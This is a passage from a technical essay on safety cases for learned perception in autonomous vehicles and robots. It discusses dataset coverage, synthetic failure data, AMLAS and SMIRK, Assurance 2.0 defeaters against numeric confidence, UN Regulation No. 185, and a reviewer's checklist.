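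For completeness, Hawkins requires samples of "each viable combination" of six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. These features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, including any that cannot occur. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign. Spread evenly, the images would provide about 30 per combination, but fewer than one per combination for each class of sign. A developer who adopts this wording should check early whether their dataset is large enough to satisfy it.

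The real dataset contains too few images of heavy rain, so the example adds synthetic ones. A simple mathematical model produces fog, and generative AI produces glare and rain. People check a random sample of the generated images for relevance and accuracy, but a visual check cannot establish fidelity. The final test set also contains altered images of difficult conditions, so its results have the same weakness.

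In one of these tests, the chosen model keeps the required precision up to a synthetic haze level of 0.5. A developer would have to convert this level into a visibility in metres and confirm it in real fog before using it as an ODD limit.

Two features of the example are worth copying. People who did not develop the model create the final test data, and the requirement for equal numbers of each sign applies to the training data but not to these test data. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) go further and propose measurable dataset requirements, because they regard existing standards as high-level guidance.

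#### AMLAS and SMIRK

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, also has developers check whether data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Each of its six stages, from defining the scope of the argument to deploying the model, produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. Developers still have to decide how much evidence is enough. For the delivery robot, AMLAS would give the argument a sound order, but the tolerance, the exposure weights and the allowance would have to come from the developer's analysis.

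The SMIRK safety case applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking. Like the delivery robot, SMIRK has a second model that rejects images that differ too much from the training data. Its designers chose a very small ODD, which makes coverage much easier to argue. They took the training and test images from the same simulator that the demonstrator runs in.

This makes SMIRK's argument consistent, because the test images come from the same source as the images the system processes in operation. The argument doesn't have to include the claim that simulated pedestrians affect the detector as real ones would. A developer who copies the argument for a physical robot has to add that claim and the paired tests to support it.

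#### A warehouse vehicle

Automated guided vehicles, which carry goods along fixed routes in factories and warehouses, traditionally don't use learned vision in their safety functions. A more flexible mobile robot might use learned vision to recognise when a worker waves it through, and the dangerous error is detecting a signal that nobody gave.

The safety case for such a robot can make two separate claims. The first is that the robot wrongly detects a signal in at most one of N cases, with a stated confidence. The second is that the developer has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means improving the model until further gains no longer justify their cost. Both are necessary, because a robot can still be unsafe after its developer has done everything practicable.

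Manufactured failures can support a claim about the developer's effort or a claim that the model meets a numerical target, but the same images should not support both. Images used to train or improve the model are evidence of effort. Only test data that represent operating conditions and were not used in development can support the numerical target. For a target of at most one error in N = 10,000 cases, the developer would need about 30,000 independent cases without an error for 95% confidence, and about 92,000 for 99.99%.

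### Numbers or defeaters

Safety engineers disagree about how to express confidence in a whole argument. Some calculate it, using bounds like those of Salay and colleagues or the subjective logic in CUBICS. Others search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed this second approach as Assurance 2.0.

The strongest reason to use numbers is that they show how much each weakness matters. The delivery robot's argument looked complete, but when the developer replaced its estimates with bounds, the total came to almost twice the criterion. Numbers also connect a component's performance to the safety of the whole system. Salay and colleagues criticise an earlier safety-case template by Bloomfield and others for leaving out this connection. One of the template's sample claims gives a detector's accuracy on images of traffic lights, and another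 gives the vehicle's crash rate, but the template does not show how the first affects the second.

A supporter of Assurance 2.0 could reply that the calculated confidence depends on assumptions it does not measure. The 75% for the delivery robot does not include the chance that the analysts forgot about people lying down. It also depends on the distance sensor working as well in unflagged misses as it did in the staged ones, which it would not do if mud covered both sensors. A precise figure may discourage a reviewer from asking about either problem.

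Under Assurance 2.0, developers try to write each step so that the lower claims logically imply the higher one. They then look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim could be false. They can refute a defeater with evidence, change the robot or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why it is tolerable. For example, a reviewer of the delivery robot might object that nine real misses beside glass are too few to accept the generated glass images. The developer could collect 51 more, find that the predictor flags 56 of the 60, and record the defeater as resolved. Looking for defeaters is also a good way to find items missing from a list, which no formula will reveal.

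The counterargument is that doubts can be acceptable individually but not in combination. Suppose severe conditions make up 6% of the robot's encounters instead of 3%. With the bounds above and credit for the distance sensor, the total rises to 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which still meets the criterion. If instead new causes are as common among long misses as the small sample of 40 suggested, the total is 9.4 × 10⁻⁶, which also meets it. If both are true, the total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the robot fails the criterion. A developer who resolved the two defeaters separately would have accepted the robot.

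The approaches are partly compatible, since Salay and colleagues take the rule about logical steps from Rushby, and Assurance 2.0 allows probabilities for individual pieces of evidence. They disagree over whether one number can summarise the whole case. For the delivery robot it probably can't, because nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability that the analysts forgot an attribute. The developer should calculate bounds wherever there is a sample, keep a list of defeaters for everything else, and recalculate the total with all the accepted doubts included at once.

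### What assessors now require

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems at its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to the vehicle-rules register GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* gives January 2027 as the date it takes effect. The regulation belongs to a 1958 international agreement under which national authorities approve vehicle types. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 agreement, including the United States, are expected to start bringing such a text into their national rules or give notice that they cannot.

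Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests, as the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show. Four requirements matter most for a coverage argument:

- **Safety case:** Manufacturers must submit claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, which describes the January draft. Foretellix quotes a provision that calls for the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage".
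- **Scenarios:** By Foretellix's account, these must include normal driving, critical situations and system failures, as well as conditions at the boundaries of the ODD. Assessors judge the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests, so one kind of test can fill a gap left by another.
- **Simulation credibility:** Test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria, as UN News (2026) reports. For a developer of manufactured failures, this is the fidelity claim.
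- **In-service reporting:** Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles continuously and report critical and significant occurrences.

Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading. The passages it quotes use the word "reasonable", which leaves the assessor considerable freedom. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the January draft also set no single performance figure. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, asked for clearer and more objective requirements in its comments on the draft.

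A guidance document will help assessors interpret the rules, and some proposals for it concern coverage. In April 2026, the European Commission suggested judging coverage by operating environment, driving competence, type of scenario and compliance with road rules. None of the four would be enough alone, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Another Commission proposal encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that it removed references to statistical methods for assessing sample size. If that wording stays, an assessor could accept either side's approach to confidence.

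GlobalAutoRegs reports that WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed that the passage on links between parts of the ODD also refer to the values of attributes. This would help with combinations such as rain on dry pavement, where only some values of the two attributes exclude each other. GlobalAutoRegs also lists at least two further rounds of amendments to the regulations, with final drafts due by January 2029.

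Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. A pavement robot would normally need permission under separate local or national rules, but its developer can borrow the regulation's requirements for a safety case, and can borrow from ISO 21448 in the same way. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still the one to cite, because the next edition was only a working draft when ISO registered it in July 2026.

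Robot standards fit the machine more closely but help less with learned perception. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which usually detect people with a safety-rated laser scanner. ISO 13482 was written for personal care robots. Both are useful for the delivery robot's brakes, speed limits and distance sensor. UL 4600 is the better guide for the argument itself, because it covers safety cases for autonomous products, including those other than cars. The developer would still have to justify the list, the fidelity checks and the allowance under any of the three.

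### A review checklist

Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, assesses the structure of an argument by comparing it with safety cases that others have already reviewed, then examines the quality of the evidence separately. Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing a Safety Case*, work from the bottom up, judging how well the evidence supports each claim before they judge the whole. A reviewer of a coverage argument can do the same with these questions:

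| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Which versions of the ODD, detector and predictor does the claim name? | The claim refers only to "the system" |
| Where did the list of conditions come from? | Its entries match the simulator's menu |
| What did the developer remove from the list, and why? | Coverage rose without any new tests |
| How do the manufactured failures compare with real ones? | The only check was whether the images look realistic |
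| When did the developer set the tolerance? | It is just wide enough for the observed gap |
| Did the training and test failures come from different generators? | The predictor also flags harmless generated scenes |
| Where do the exposure weights come from? | Every condition has the same weight, or the weights are shares of time instead of encounters |
| How many independent trials are there? | Thousands of frames come from a few dozen approaches |
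| What evidence supports the allowance for unlisted types? | The allowance is zero, or simply what the listed types left over |
| Who looked for defeaters, and what changed as a result? | The author found them all, resolved them all and changed nothing |
| Which field results would withdraw the claim? | The robots upload recordings only when the predictor raises a flag |
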